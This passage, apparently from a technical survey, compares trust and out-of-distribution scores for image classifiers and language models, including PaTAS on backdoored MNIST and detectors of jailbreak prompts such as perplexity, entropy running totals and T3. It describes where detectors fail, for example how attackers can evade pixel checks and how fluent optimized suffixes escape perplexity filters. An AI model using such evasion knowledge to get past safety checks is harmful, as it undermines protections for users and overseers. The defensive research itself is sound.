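The *consistency* branch compares the class probabilities for the original image with those for the mirrored and cropped versions. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities are identical. A shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.063, so the branch can detect instability even when the top class stays the same.

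TriScore converts its energy, boundary and consistency values to standard deviations above their averages on at most 5,000 clean validation images. It then gives the most weight to the branch whose value most exceeds its usual range. Suppose the three values are 0.5, 3.0 and 0.6, and the upper limits of their usual ranges are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The excesses are 0, 2.5 and 0.1. Dividing these by 0.6 and applying softmax gives the boundary branch 97% of the weight. The final score is 2.9, whereas a plain average would dilute the high boundary value to 1.4.

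The score requires three forward passes and three short backward passes per input. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, this took 65 seconds in total, compared with 26 for maximum probability and 380 for a nearest-neighbour score.

Gursoy and Mansard ran ten attacks against each of four networks trained on ImageNet and compared TriScore with 15 other scores. RegNet is a convolutional network and Swin-T a transformer. The AUROCs below are averages over the ten attacks:

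| Network | Maximum probability | Energy | Best rival | TriScore | Clean images rejected when TriScore catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.596 | 0.546 | 0.604 | 0.621 | 88.6% |
| RegNet | 0.614 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.584 | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.631 | 84.1% |
| Swin-T | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.654 | 0.659 | 80.0% |

TriScore has the highest average on every network, but only by small margins, and none of the scores detects attacks well enough for practical use. The last column treats abnormal inputs as positive. Catching 95% of the attacks would mean rejecting most clean images. Several other scores did worse than guessing, including GradNorm on two of the four networks and ODIN on ResNet-50, so they tended to assign more trust to attacked images than to clean ones.

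The attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they targeted the classifier but not TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard say their method does not withstand an attacker who also targets the detector.

On ordinary OOD images, TriScore averaged an AUROC of 0.827. Seven of the competing methods scored higher, up to 0.871, and maximum probability reached about 0.823 without any extra passes. The adaptive weighting helped mainly on attacks, where it averaged 0.658, compared with 0.619 for equal weights. Combining scores also helps more generally. A mixture of maximum probability, a form of entropy and nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.668 on the same attacks, but it must store and search features from the whole training set.

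### Stable wrong answers

An OOD input can lie deep inside the region that a network assigns to one class. Small changes then don't alter the answer, so a stability score rates the input as trustworthy. The airplane, cat and truck network of Li and colleagues is a likely example. It places dogs among the cats, so mirroring a dog image or slightly shifting the weights would probably not change the answer to "airplane" or "truck". The weak result of trust intervals on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 may have a similar cause, because many CIFAR-100 photographs share features with one of the ten known classes.

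Softmax makes the problem worse for scores that compare probabilities. With two classes, raising the gap between the logits from 1 to 1.5 increases the top probability by 0.087, while raising it from 6 to 6.5 adds only 0.001, almost 90 times less. The same disturbance therefore changes the probability much less when the network is already confident, so measured stability partly repeats the confidence it is supposed to check. Gursoy and Mansard found that, on clean images, their boundary branch was closely related to softmax confidence and mostly picked out hard examples.

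Changing the weights offers some protection far from the training data, but only where the copies disagree about the class. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the logits of every copy by ten. For two copies and two classes, $M$ changes as follows:

| Logits from the two copies | $M$ | $M$ after multiplying the input by ten |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (3, 1) | 30 | 48,000 |
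| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 6.1 | 2.4 |

As inputs move away from the data, $M$ correctly falls if the copies favour different classes, because each copy assigns nearly all its probability to its own class. But copies that favour the same class end up agreeing almost perfectly.

Adversarial inputs raise a related difficulty, because stability under one kind of change does not imply stability under another. The table shows how each part of TriScore did on its own against BIM, the many-step attack, in AUROC:

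| Network | Energy | Boundary | Consistency | TriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.699 | 0.588 |
| RegNet | 0.718 | 0.629 | 0.638 | 0.758 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.592 | 0.651 |
| Swin-T | 0.607 | 0.638 | 0.628 | 0.707 |

On ResNet-50, the attacked images were about as far from the decision boundary as clean ones, and their energy looked slightly more normal. Consistency under mirroring and cropping still detected many of them, probably because the attacker had fitted the pixel changes to the image in its original position. Consistency alone therefore worked better than the full combination. On RegNet, energy was the best single signal and consistency was clearly weaker.

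TriScore reached only 0.540 against both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on ViT-B/16, even though these attacks stop just past the decision boundary and should be easy for a stability score to detect. One possible reason is that many clean ImageNet photographs also lie near a boundary, because many of the thousand classes look alike. Gursoy and Mansard recommend checking which branches work on a given network before using them, but they do not yet have a way to do this automatically from clean data.

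## Trust calculated from evidence about inputs and weights

An answer can be confident, stable and based on ordinary features but still be wrong because the training data were false, as with the stop sign and the Post-it note. None of the scores described so far takes into account how reliable the training data were. *Subjective logic*, a formal system set out by Audun Jøsang, provides a way to do this. Researchers have used it to attach opinions to inputs, labels and weights, and to calculate from those opinions how well supported an answer is.

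### From observations to an opinion

An opinion concerns a statement, such as "this pixel value is reliable". Its belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$ usually come from counting observations:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

Here $r$ observations support the statement and $s$ contradict it. The *prior weight* $W$, normally 2, sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. A single number, the *projected probability*, summarises the opinion by counting part of the uncertainty as belief:

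$$P = b + a\,u$$

The *base rate* $a$ is the probability of the statement before any evidence, and 0.5 is the usual choice.

| Supporting | Contradicting | Opinion $(b, d, u)$ | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 8 | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 |

Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, give the example of a shopper who finds ten reports that a product is good and ten that it is bad. The shopper's projected probability that the product is good is 0.5, the same as for someone who has read no reports, and the two differ only in their uncertainty.

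Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution over the probability that the statement is true. With a base rate of 0.5 and a prior weight of 2, the distribution has parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$, so it is uniform when there is no evidence. Its mean always equals the projected probability.

### Evidence read from the logits

Classifiers choose between more than two answers, so an opinion about the class needs one belief per class. Such opinions match Dirichlet distributions one to one, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir built a classifier on this match in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and

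$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The version of evidential uncertainty in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates, converts logits to evidence with $e_k = \log(1 + e^{z_k})$. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give an uncertainty of 0.26, and logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 0.33. Evidential uncertainty, like the energy score, can therefore differ between two inputs with the same softmax probabilities.

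The training loss has two parts. The first falls as the correct class's share of the total grows, and the second pulls the distribution towards the uniform distribution, which represents no evidence. Unlike the training of prior networks, evidential training uses no abnormal inputs and relies on the second part of the loss to keep evidence low away from the training data.

The evidence in this method still comes from the logits, so a network that learned from false labels will output evidence for false answers. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) tested an evidential convolutional network on MNIST. The network's score separated right from wrong answers on clean digits with an AUROC of 0.996, the highest in the comparison, but separated clean digits from corrupted ones with an AUROC of only 0.527.

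### Opinions inside a neuron

PaTAS, short for Parallel Trust Assessment System, takes its evidence from the inputs, the labels and the course of training instead. It runs a second calculation alongside the network, in which every number in the network has an opinion attached. Ouattara and colleagues explain the calculation with a single neuron that predicts the rent of an apartment:

$$\text{rent} = 10 \times \text{size} + 100 \times \text{rooms}$$

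Where the neuron multiplies an input by a weight, PaTAS *discounts* the opinion on the input by the projected probability $P$ of the opinion on the weight:

$$(b, d, u) \;\rightarrow\; \big(Pb,\; Pd,\; 1 - P(b+d)\big)$$

Where the neuron adds two products, PaTAS *fuses* the two discounted opinions:

$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2}, \qquad d = \frac{d_1 u_2 + d_2 u_1}{u_1+u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{2\,u_1 u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

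This is *averaging fusion*, which converts both opinions back into counts of observations, averages the counts, and converts the result into an opinion. Subjective logic also has a cumulative version that adds the counts, which suits independent sources.

Suppose eight observations support the size and eight support its weight. The weight's projected probability is 0.9, so the size contributes $(0.72, 0, 0.28)$. Let the weight for the number of rooms be fully trusted, so that the opinion on the rooms passes through unchanged. The opinion on the predicted rent then depends on what is known about the rooms:

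| Evidence about the number of rooms | Opinion on the rooms | Opinion on the rent | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight observations for | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.77, 0, 0.23) | 0.88 |
| None | (0, 0, 1) | (0.56, 0, 0.44) | 0.78 |
| Eight observations against | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.30, 0.47, 0.23) | 0.42 |

Missing evidence lowers trust a little, and evidence against an input lowers it a lot.

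This calculation does not use the numbers 10 and 100. An input with a weight close to zero barely affects the prediction, yet the opinion about it counts as much as any other. The opinion on the output therefore describes the quality of everything in the sum, including parts that made no difference to the answer.

Ouattara and colleagues prove two properties of the scheme. If nothing is known about the input, nothing is known about the output, however good the weights are. A fully trusted input gives an output with no disbelief, even when the weights are very bad, because discounting turns doubt about a weight into uncertainty. In PaTAS, a bad weight can therefore leave an answer unsupported, but it can't show that the answer is false.

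### DeepTrust and its convolutional successor

In 2020, Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan used their method DeepTrust to propagate opinions through multi-layer networks. They found that disbelief about the training data lowered trust in the network far more than uncertainty did, and that some belief remained even when the data were completely uncertain. They also report that trust and accuracy are not necessarily correlated.

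The surviving belief may come partly from how DeepTrust combines opinions. It uses subjective logic's multiplication operator, which is meant for the statement that two things are both true. Multiplying a fully trusted weight, $(1, 0, 0)$, by an input about which nothing is known, $(0, 0, 1)$, gives $(0.33, 0, 0.67)$ when both base rates are 0.5, so a third of the mass becomes belief without any evidence about the input. The discounting operator gives $(0, 0, 1)$ in the same case. If the weight is fully distrusted, multiplication produces full disbelief, while discounting produces full uncertainty.

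In one application, DeepTrust gave a projected probability of 0.21 to the prediction that Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election and 0.5 to the prediction that Trump would. Cheng and colleagues present this as a sign that the Trump prediction was more than twice as trustworthy. With a base rate of 0.5, however, an opinion with no evidence also has a projected probability of 0.5. The result is more convincing as a warning about confident polls, which is their weaker reading. Ouattara and colleagues left DeepTrust out of their experiments, noting that it has no public implementation.

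In *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2022) list further limits of DeepTrust. It handles only fully connected layers, needs an opinion on the dataset in advance, and assigns the same opinion to every weight. Their extension to convolutional networks forms a separate opinion for each weight from its gradients during training. A gradient no larger than the average counts as evidence for trusting the weight, and a larger one as evidence against.

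Their choice of input opinions is harder to defend. A pixel with brightness $f$ between 0 and 1 gets the opinion $(f, 0, 1-f)$, so a white pixel has full belief and a black one has full uncertainty. The photographic negative of an image would receive quite different opinions, although it is just as reliable.

The extension can also use trust to change the network's predictions. Convolutional networks often shrink their feature maps by keeping the largest value in each small window, but the modified network keeps the most trusted value instead. This raised accuracy from 34% to 48% on CIFAR-10 images with noise added at unknown positions and strengths, and lowered it from 72% to 70% on clean images.

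A separate experiment in the same paper bears directly on unfamiliar and altered inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and then judged individual test images by their saliency maps, which record how strongly each pixel affects the network. Small gradients counted as evidence for an image and large ones as evidence against it. The average trust was as follows:

| Test images | Average trust |
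|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise, as OOD data | 0.61 |
| Clean, with wrong labels | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, five attacks | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that OOD and adversarial samples are less trustworthy than clean data. They suggest using this finding for detection and generalisation in future work, but explicitly do not claim that the method can identify attacks.

The caution is justified because averages do not show how much the groups overlap. The only OOD data was pure noise, which produced the smallest gap, 0.05.

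The wrongly labelled images differ from clean ones only in their labels, yet their average trust is 0.12 lower, so the trust calculation must use the label. An attack makes the network's answer disagree with the true label, and that disagreement alone may explain much of the lower trust on adversarial images. Like question-answer trust, this method is limited because the true label of a new input is unknown.

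### How PaTAS forms opinions on weights

PaTAS also learns about weights from gradients, but it takes into account whether the labels behind those gradients are reliable. All weights start with the opinion $(0, 0, 1)$. For each batch of training examples, PaTAS then works through four steps:

1. It combines the opinions on the batch's labels into one.
2. For each neuron, it counts the gradients of the incoming weights. Those below a threshold $\epsilon$ are evidence for the neuron and the rest are evidence against it. Eight small gradients and two large ones give the opinion $(0.67, 0.17, 0.17)$.
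3. It adjusts this opinion for the labels. Large gradients lead to distrust if the labels are trusted, to a milder $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ if nothing is known about the labels, and to full uncertainty if the labels are distrusted.
4. It fuses the result into the opinion on each incoming weight. It then multiplies that opinion by another one, which takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief from the opinions on the weight's input and on the labels.

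The reasoning is that a good weight should not need repeated correction when the network trains on good data. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that gradient size is an imperfect sign of whether the weight and data are good, because the learning rate, the random choice of batches and flat regions of the loss also affect it.

Small gradients do not prove that a weight is good, because a network that has fully learned a set of false labels also has small gradients. In that case PaTAS gives a result of uncertainty rather than trust, but only because someone has specified that the labels are untrustworthy. This information has to come from outside the network.

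Counting gradients makes a neuron's initial uncertainty depend on its number of inputs, because the number of observations in step 2 equals the number of incoming weights. A neuron with 16 inputs always starts from an uncertainty of $2/18 = 0.11$ and one with 128 inputs from $2/130 = 0.015$, regardless of the amount of training data. This may partly explain why trust on MNIST rose from 0.306 to 0.337 as the hidden layer grew from 16 to 128 units, with no assumptions about the training data. Treating the data as trusted, and training on undamaged images, raised the smallest network's trust to 0.778.

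A test on breast cancer data shows how much the outcome depends on the opinions supplied. The dataset has 569 tumours with 30 measurements each. Ouattara and colleagues damaged the measurements, the labels or both, and gave PaTAS opinions to match: trusted for clean data, uncertain for noisy data, and distrusted for data they had replaced. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, belief in the output for a fully trusted input was:

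| Opinion on measurements | Opinion on labels | Belief | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 85% |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 85% |
| Distrusted | Any | 0 | 41–55% |
| Any | Distrusted | 0 | 3–4% |

An opinion on the labels is most useful in the bottom row. Flipping every label in a two-class problem produced a network that was right on 96% to 98% of its training data and almost none of the clean test data. An engineer could not have detected the problem from the training accuracy, but PaTAS reported zero belief.

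The two rows with 85% accuracy have the same kind of damage but differ in the opinion used to describe it. Treating the damage as partly distrusted instead of uncertain cut the belief from 0.28 to 0.11. Lowering the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0.01 also cut the top row's belief from 0.88 to 0.62. Belief values can be used to compare networks assessed in the same way, but 0.3 has no fixed meaning as a level of trust. Belief also follows accuracy only loosely. It fell by about two thirds between the first and second rows, while accuracy fell by one percentage point.

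### Opinions on inputs and the active path

An engineer seldom knows which pixels to trust, so PaTAS can also estimate input opinions by comparing each pixel with the training data. Let $z_j$ be the distance of pixel $j$ from its training average, measured in that pixel's standard deviations. The *conformity* of the pixel is

$$g_j = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\max(z_j - 1,\, 0)^2\Big).$$

Conformity is 1 for any value within one standard deviation, 0.61 at two, and 0.14 at three. Each pixel contributes $50\,w_j$ units of evidence, and the share $g_j$ of these units supports the input. The weight $w_j$ is high for pixels that hardly vary in the training data and is capped at 64. PaTAS adds up the evidence from all pixels and converts the total into a projected probability, $P_{\text{input}}$.

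For example, an image might have only two pixels, a corner pixel that is nearly always black and has a weight of 50, and a middle pixel that has a weight of 1. If the corner pixel is white and the middle pixel is normal, the evidence is 50 for and 2,500 against, so $P_{\text{input}}$ is 0.02. If the corner pixel is black and the middle pixel is abnormal, $P_{\text{input}}$ is 0.98. The score depends almost entirely on whether the pixels that are nearly always black stay black.

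For the network's side of the assessment, PaTAS builds a temporary copy of the trust calculation that contains only the neurons active for this input. Ouattara and colleagues call the result the *inference-path trust assessment*. In convolutional networks, where one filter serves many positions, each filter counts in proportion to the share of positions at which it was active. The projected probability of the path, $P_{\text{model}}$, then enters the final score together with the softmax confidence $\hat{p}$:

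$$P = P_{\text{model}} \cdot P_{\text{input}}, \qquad \text{score} = P\,\hat{p} + \frac{1-P}{K}$$

With ten classes, a confidence of 0.99, a path trust of 0.9 and an input trust of 0.5, the score is 0.50. If either kind of trust falls to zero, the score drops to 0.1, the probability of picking the right class at random. The second calculation takes about three times as much arithmetic as the network but doesn't change the network's answers.

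### Poisoned sixes

For the backdoor experiment, Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of the MNIST training images by putting a patch in the top-left corner and swapping the labels of patched 6s and 9s. They set PaTAS to assign distrust to the patch pixels and the swapped labels, and trust to everything else.

Assuming a fully trusted input, PaTAS assigned a trust of 0.884 to the active path for clean 3s and 0.503 to the path for clean 6s. The network still classified nearly all clean 6s correctly (97.4% with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels), so the low trust is a poor guide to whether those answers are right. It does reflect how well the training data supports them, because the network learned what a 6 looks like partly from false labels. An engineer could use the low trust to find which classes were affected, although in this test PaTAS already had that information.

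Patched 6s also received 0.503, even though the network misclassified 99% of them. The path therefore does not separate patched 6s from clean ones. An earlier version of the paper reported a small difference, 0.449 against 0.482, on a network with two classes. In the revised experiment, the doubt about the whole class comes from the weights, and the patch does not add to it.

The input opinions did separate patched from clean images, with an AUROC of 1.000, when PaTAS estimated them from clean training data without any knowledge of the patch. The top-left corner of an MNIST image is almost always black, so a bright patch there gives unexpected values to some of the most heavily weighted pixels.

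When the estimates came from the poisoned data, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 because the attack had made the patch common in that data. If a pixel is white in a third of the training images and black in the others, its average is 0.33 and its standard deviation 0.47. A white value is then only 1.4 standard deviations from the average, and its conformity is 0.92. Detecting the patch reliably requires images that the attacker has not altered.

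Attacks that alter inputs only at test time are outside PaTAS's threat model, and Ouattara and colleagues did not test the gradient attacks that other researchers use. Judging by its formulas, PaTAS offers little protection against small changes because it treats every pixel as having a standard deviation of at least 2% of the data's range. A change of 0.007, as in the panda example, would leave even a constant pixel with full conformity. The much larger changes common on MNIST, such as 0.3, would lower the conformity of pixels that normally vary little, but an attacker who knew about the check could restrict the changes to the middle of the image, where pixels vary more. The path does not help either, because the attack does not change the weights or their opinions.

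### Clothing among digits, digits among clothing

Ouattara and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection with MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing images, training on each dataset in turn. With a fully connected network trained on digits, input conformity alone separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 1.000. The full score, which also propagates trust through the network, did slightly worse, at 0.975.

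The results for convolutional networks cover both directions. To create the corrupted images, Ouattara and colleagues replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values. The table gives AUROCs for separating each group from clean data:

| Score | Digits: clothing | Digits: corrupted | Clothing: digits | Clothing: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaTAS, full score | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.201 | 0.859 |
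| Input conformity alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 | 0.994 |
| Maximum probability | 0.967 | 0.662 | 0.281 | 0.711 |
| Dropout | 0.978 | 0.605 | 0.712 | 0.616 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.608 | 0.522 |

In each heading, the word before the colon names the training data. When the network is trained on clothing, conformity does no better than chance at telling digits from clothing, and the full score rates digits as more trustworthy than clothing.

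The conformity result follows from the shapes in the images. Clothing fills much of the frame, so it has bright values at many pixels that are black in nearly every MNIST image. A digit is a few thin strokes on a black background, so the pixels that are usually black in the clothing data stay black. In the middle of the frame, where garments vary from black to white, no value is unusual. If a pixel there has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35, pure black and pure white both have a conformity of 0.91. Conformity is calculated for each pixel separately, so a digit can have high conformity even though its pixels together look nothing like a shirt.

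The reversal comes from the path, because sparse digits activate few filters and the method for convolutional networks weights filters by their activity. Ouattara and colleagues explain that the method therefore assigns more trust to short paths. The softmax confidence probably contributes too, because it is part of the final score and was also reversed on this network, at 0.281. Dropout and evidential deep learning kept the usual order, so the failure is not inevitable for this pair of datasets.

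Ouattara and colleagues warn against using the full score as an OOD filter when the unfamiliar inputs resemble a subset of the training data. They also offer a diagnostic that an engineer can run before training any network, based on how many pixels vary little enough to provide reliable evidence. On MNIST, 40% of the pixels had a weight of at least 4, compared with 18% on FashionMNIST and none on photographs of German traffic signs. The AUROC for detecting corrupted images fell in the same order, from 0.972 on MNIST to 0.835 on FashionMNIST and 0.545 on the traffic signs.

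The diagnostic helps predict whether conformity can detect random damage, but it is less useful for predicting OOD detection, which also depends on unseen inputs. FashionMNIST has enough pixels that vary little to reveal most corrupted images, yet digits still pass the conformity check. The traffic-sign result also limits the backdoor finding. The Post-it attack used a road sign, and backgrounds and lighting vary so much in road-sign images that hardly any pixel gives reliable evidence. The input opinions that found every patch on MNIST could therefore easily miss the Post-it.

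Ouattara and colleagues also ran the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on the fully connected networks. They attribute PaTAS's success on OOD and corrupted inputs to the input opinions. Their only claim for the propagation is that it adds information about the network's training. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy labels had a path trust of 0.521, compared with 0.697 for one trained on clean labels. Calculating these figures required no test data.

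### Damaged images with right answers

A score that detects corrupted inputs can be worse at predicting errors. Ouattara and colleagues mixed clean and corrupted images in equal numbers and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. Maximum probability reached an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.895 for PaTAS.

PaTAS was worse than maximum probability at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones because the network still classified many of the damaged images correctly. The PaTAS score fell for all damaged images, including these, so correct answers on damaged images ranked below incorrect answers on clean ones. Maximum probability was largely unaffected by the damage, as its weak results for detecting corruption show, so it ranked the answers by how clearly the network recognised the digit or garment. A system that used PaTAS here to withhold its least trusted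 answers would discard many correct ones.

PaTAS's disadvantage nearly disappears when corruption causes errors. On CIFAR-10, where corruption did reduce accuracy, maximum probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.807, and PaTAS with 0.798. PaTAS was also the best detector of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC of 0.732 was only slightly higher than the 0.700 of maximum probability. On clean MNIST digits, both scores ranked the convolutional network's answers with an AUROC of 0.986.

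## Trust scores for unusual and hostile prompts in language models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from the tokens before it, then chooses one. A trust score can rate either the *prompt*, the text a user submits, or the answer. People and software write hostile prompts, often called jailbreaks, to make a model produce text that its developers trained it to refuse. Unlike adversarial images, these prompts need not closely resemble any harmless input.

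### What counts as an ordinary prompt

The training images define what is in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 network. A large language model's training text is harder to use this way because it is vast and developers often don't disclose it. It also usually includes code, legal documents, conversations and many languages, so very little text falls clearly outside it. Researchers therefore replace the training distribution with something they can inspect.

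Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC News articles and counted text from any other source, including CNN news, as out-of-distribution (OOD). Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, collected about 40,000 safe prompts from three public datasets and treated harmful text as OOD. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, took their baseline from the *system prompt*, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message.

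A low score means that a text is unlike BBC News, unlike a typical safe prompt or unlike the system prompt. The model may still have trained on similar text.

### How improbable the text is

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under the model. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$\text{PP}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is $0.0025^{-1/4} \approx 4.5$, as if the model had picked every token from about 4.5 equally likely ones. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be 32. Low perplexity counts as high trust.

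Long prompts dilute this signal. If four tokens in a 100-token prompt each have a probability of 0.0001 and the rest resemble the example, perplexity rises only from 4.5 to about 6.1. *Windowed perplexity* is calculated over short stretches of the prompt, and the highest value is kept, which could reach 10,000 here.

Ren and colleagues used the perplexity of a model's summaries to distinguish unfamiliar texts from BBC articles. The AUROC was 0.909 for Reddit stories but 0.424 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries therefore tended to look slightly more trustworthy than those of BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be highly probable but useless as a summary.

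Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the perplexity of the whole prompt to detect attacks. They tested it on 1,012 hostile prompts, each a harmful request followed by text that software had optimised to get past a model's refusals, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity was bound to fail, so its AUROC of about 0.5 doesn't measure how often it would fail in practice. The test set does show that harmless prompts with the same perplexity as fluent attacks are common enough for researchers to collect about a thousand of them.

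Their own method looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each token it takes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, subtracts the median entropy over the system prompt, and divides by a measure of spread. It adds the resulting values $Z_t$ to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

The highest total is the prompt's suspicion score. Alternating values of 3 and −3 never take it above 3, while ten values of 1 in a row take it to 10. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of five window lengths for each model:

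| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The gain comes mostly from adding up evidence over many tokens. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of token improbability reached an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.878 for a running total of entropy. Choosing a threshold for an unknown attack is harder. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without examples of the attack they then tested, the method lost its advantage over windowed perplexity at its standard setting.

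### How far hidden states lie from ordinary ones

A language model's *hidden states* are the features it computes for each token at each layer. Ren and colleagues averaged the last encoder layer's hidden states over an article and measured the Mahalanobis distance of that average from the BBC training articles. They also did this for the summary's hidden states, so the method can score either the input or the output.

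Plain distance also flags text that is merely odd in general. To correct for this, Ren and colleagues subtracted the distance from a broad sample of web text. An article at a distance of 900 from BBC News and 1,000 from the web gets a *relative distance* of −100, while a chat transcript at 1,300 and 1,100 gets 200. An oddly formatted BBC article at 1,500 and 1,600 also gets −100, although plain distance would rank it as the least familiar of the three. The AUROCs for the summarisation model were:

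| OOD source | Perplexity of the summary | Plain distance of the input | Relative distance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Relative distance detected legal text poorly in a translation model, with an AUROC of only 0.389. The legal text shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it better than text from the other unfamiliar sources. A low distance was therefore a reasonable guide to translation quality, even though it failed to identify the text as unfamiliar.

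*Selective generation* means withholding answers that are likely to be poor. Perplexity and distance complement each other for this purpose. Ren and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of summaries using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For perplexity, $\tau$ was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on chat dialogues. Across all the sources, $\tau$ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative distance of the summary, and 0.415 for a simple combination of their ranks.

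These experiments did not include hostile prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tested relative distance on hostile prompts, using vectors from a separate text-embedding model instead of the hidden states of the model being protected. The AUROC was below 0.5 on all six of their attack benchmarks, so hostile prompts tended to score as more ordinary than safe ones.

The T3 method converts each prompt to vectors with three embedding models. In each vector space, it draws a ball around every reference prompt that reaches that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour, then records whether any ball contains the new prompt and how many do. It also draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the test batch, then records whether this ball contains any reference prompts and what share of them it contains. These four measurements in each space give twelve numbers per prompt, and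 a model fitted only to safe prompts tests whether those numbers are typical.

The table shows one version of T3. The last column is the share of *safe* prompts it rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the harmful text:

| Benchmark | Relative distance, AUROC | T3, AUROC | Safe prompts rejected by T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.653 | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 0.599 | 0.991 | 3.5% |
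| Civil Comments | 0.556 | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.358 | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.482 | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.485 | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.387 | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.357 | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.373 | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The top three rows contain social media posts and reader comments, while the safe prompts are instructions and conversations, so T3 may partly be detecting that a tweet is not an instruction. The same problem arises when researchers compare CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers. Harmless tweets would be the natural control. Most of the other benchmarks contain requests and questions similar in form to the safe prompts, and T3 does much worse on all of them except AdvBench.

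The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. Its AUROC on toxic text stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages, but the safe prompts used for comparison came from the English reference collection, so the test cannot show whether a harmless German prompt would pass. The test batch also matters, because hostile prompts from one benchmark may be each other's nearest neighbours, which keeps the balls around them small and nearly free of reference prompts. A single hostile prompt in ordinary traffic could look more typical.

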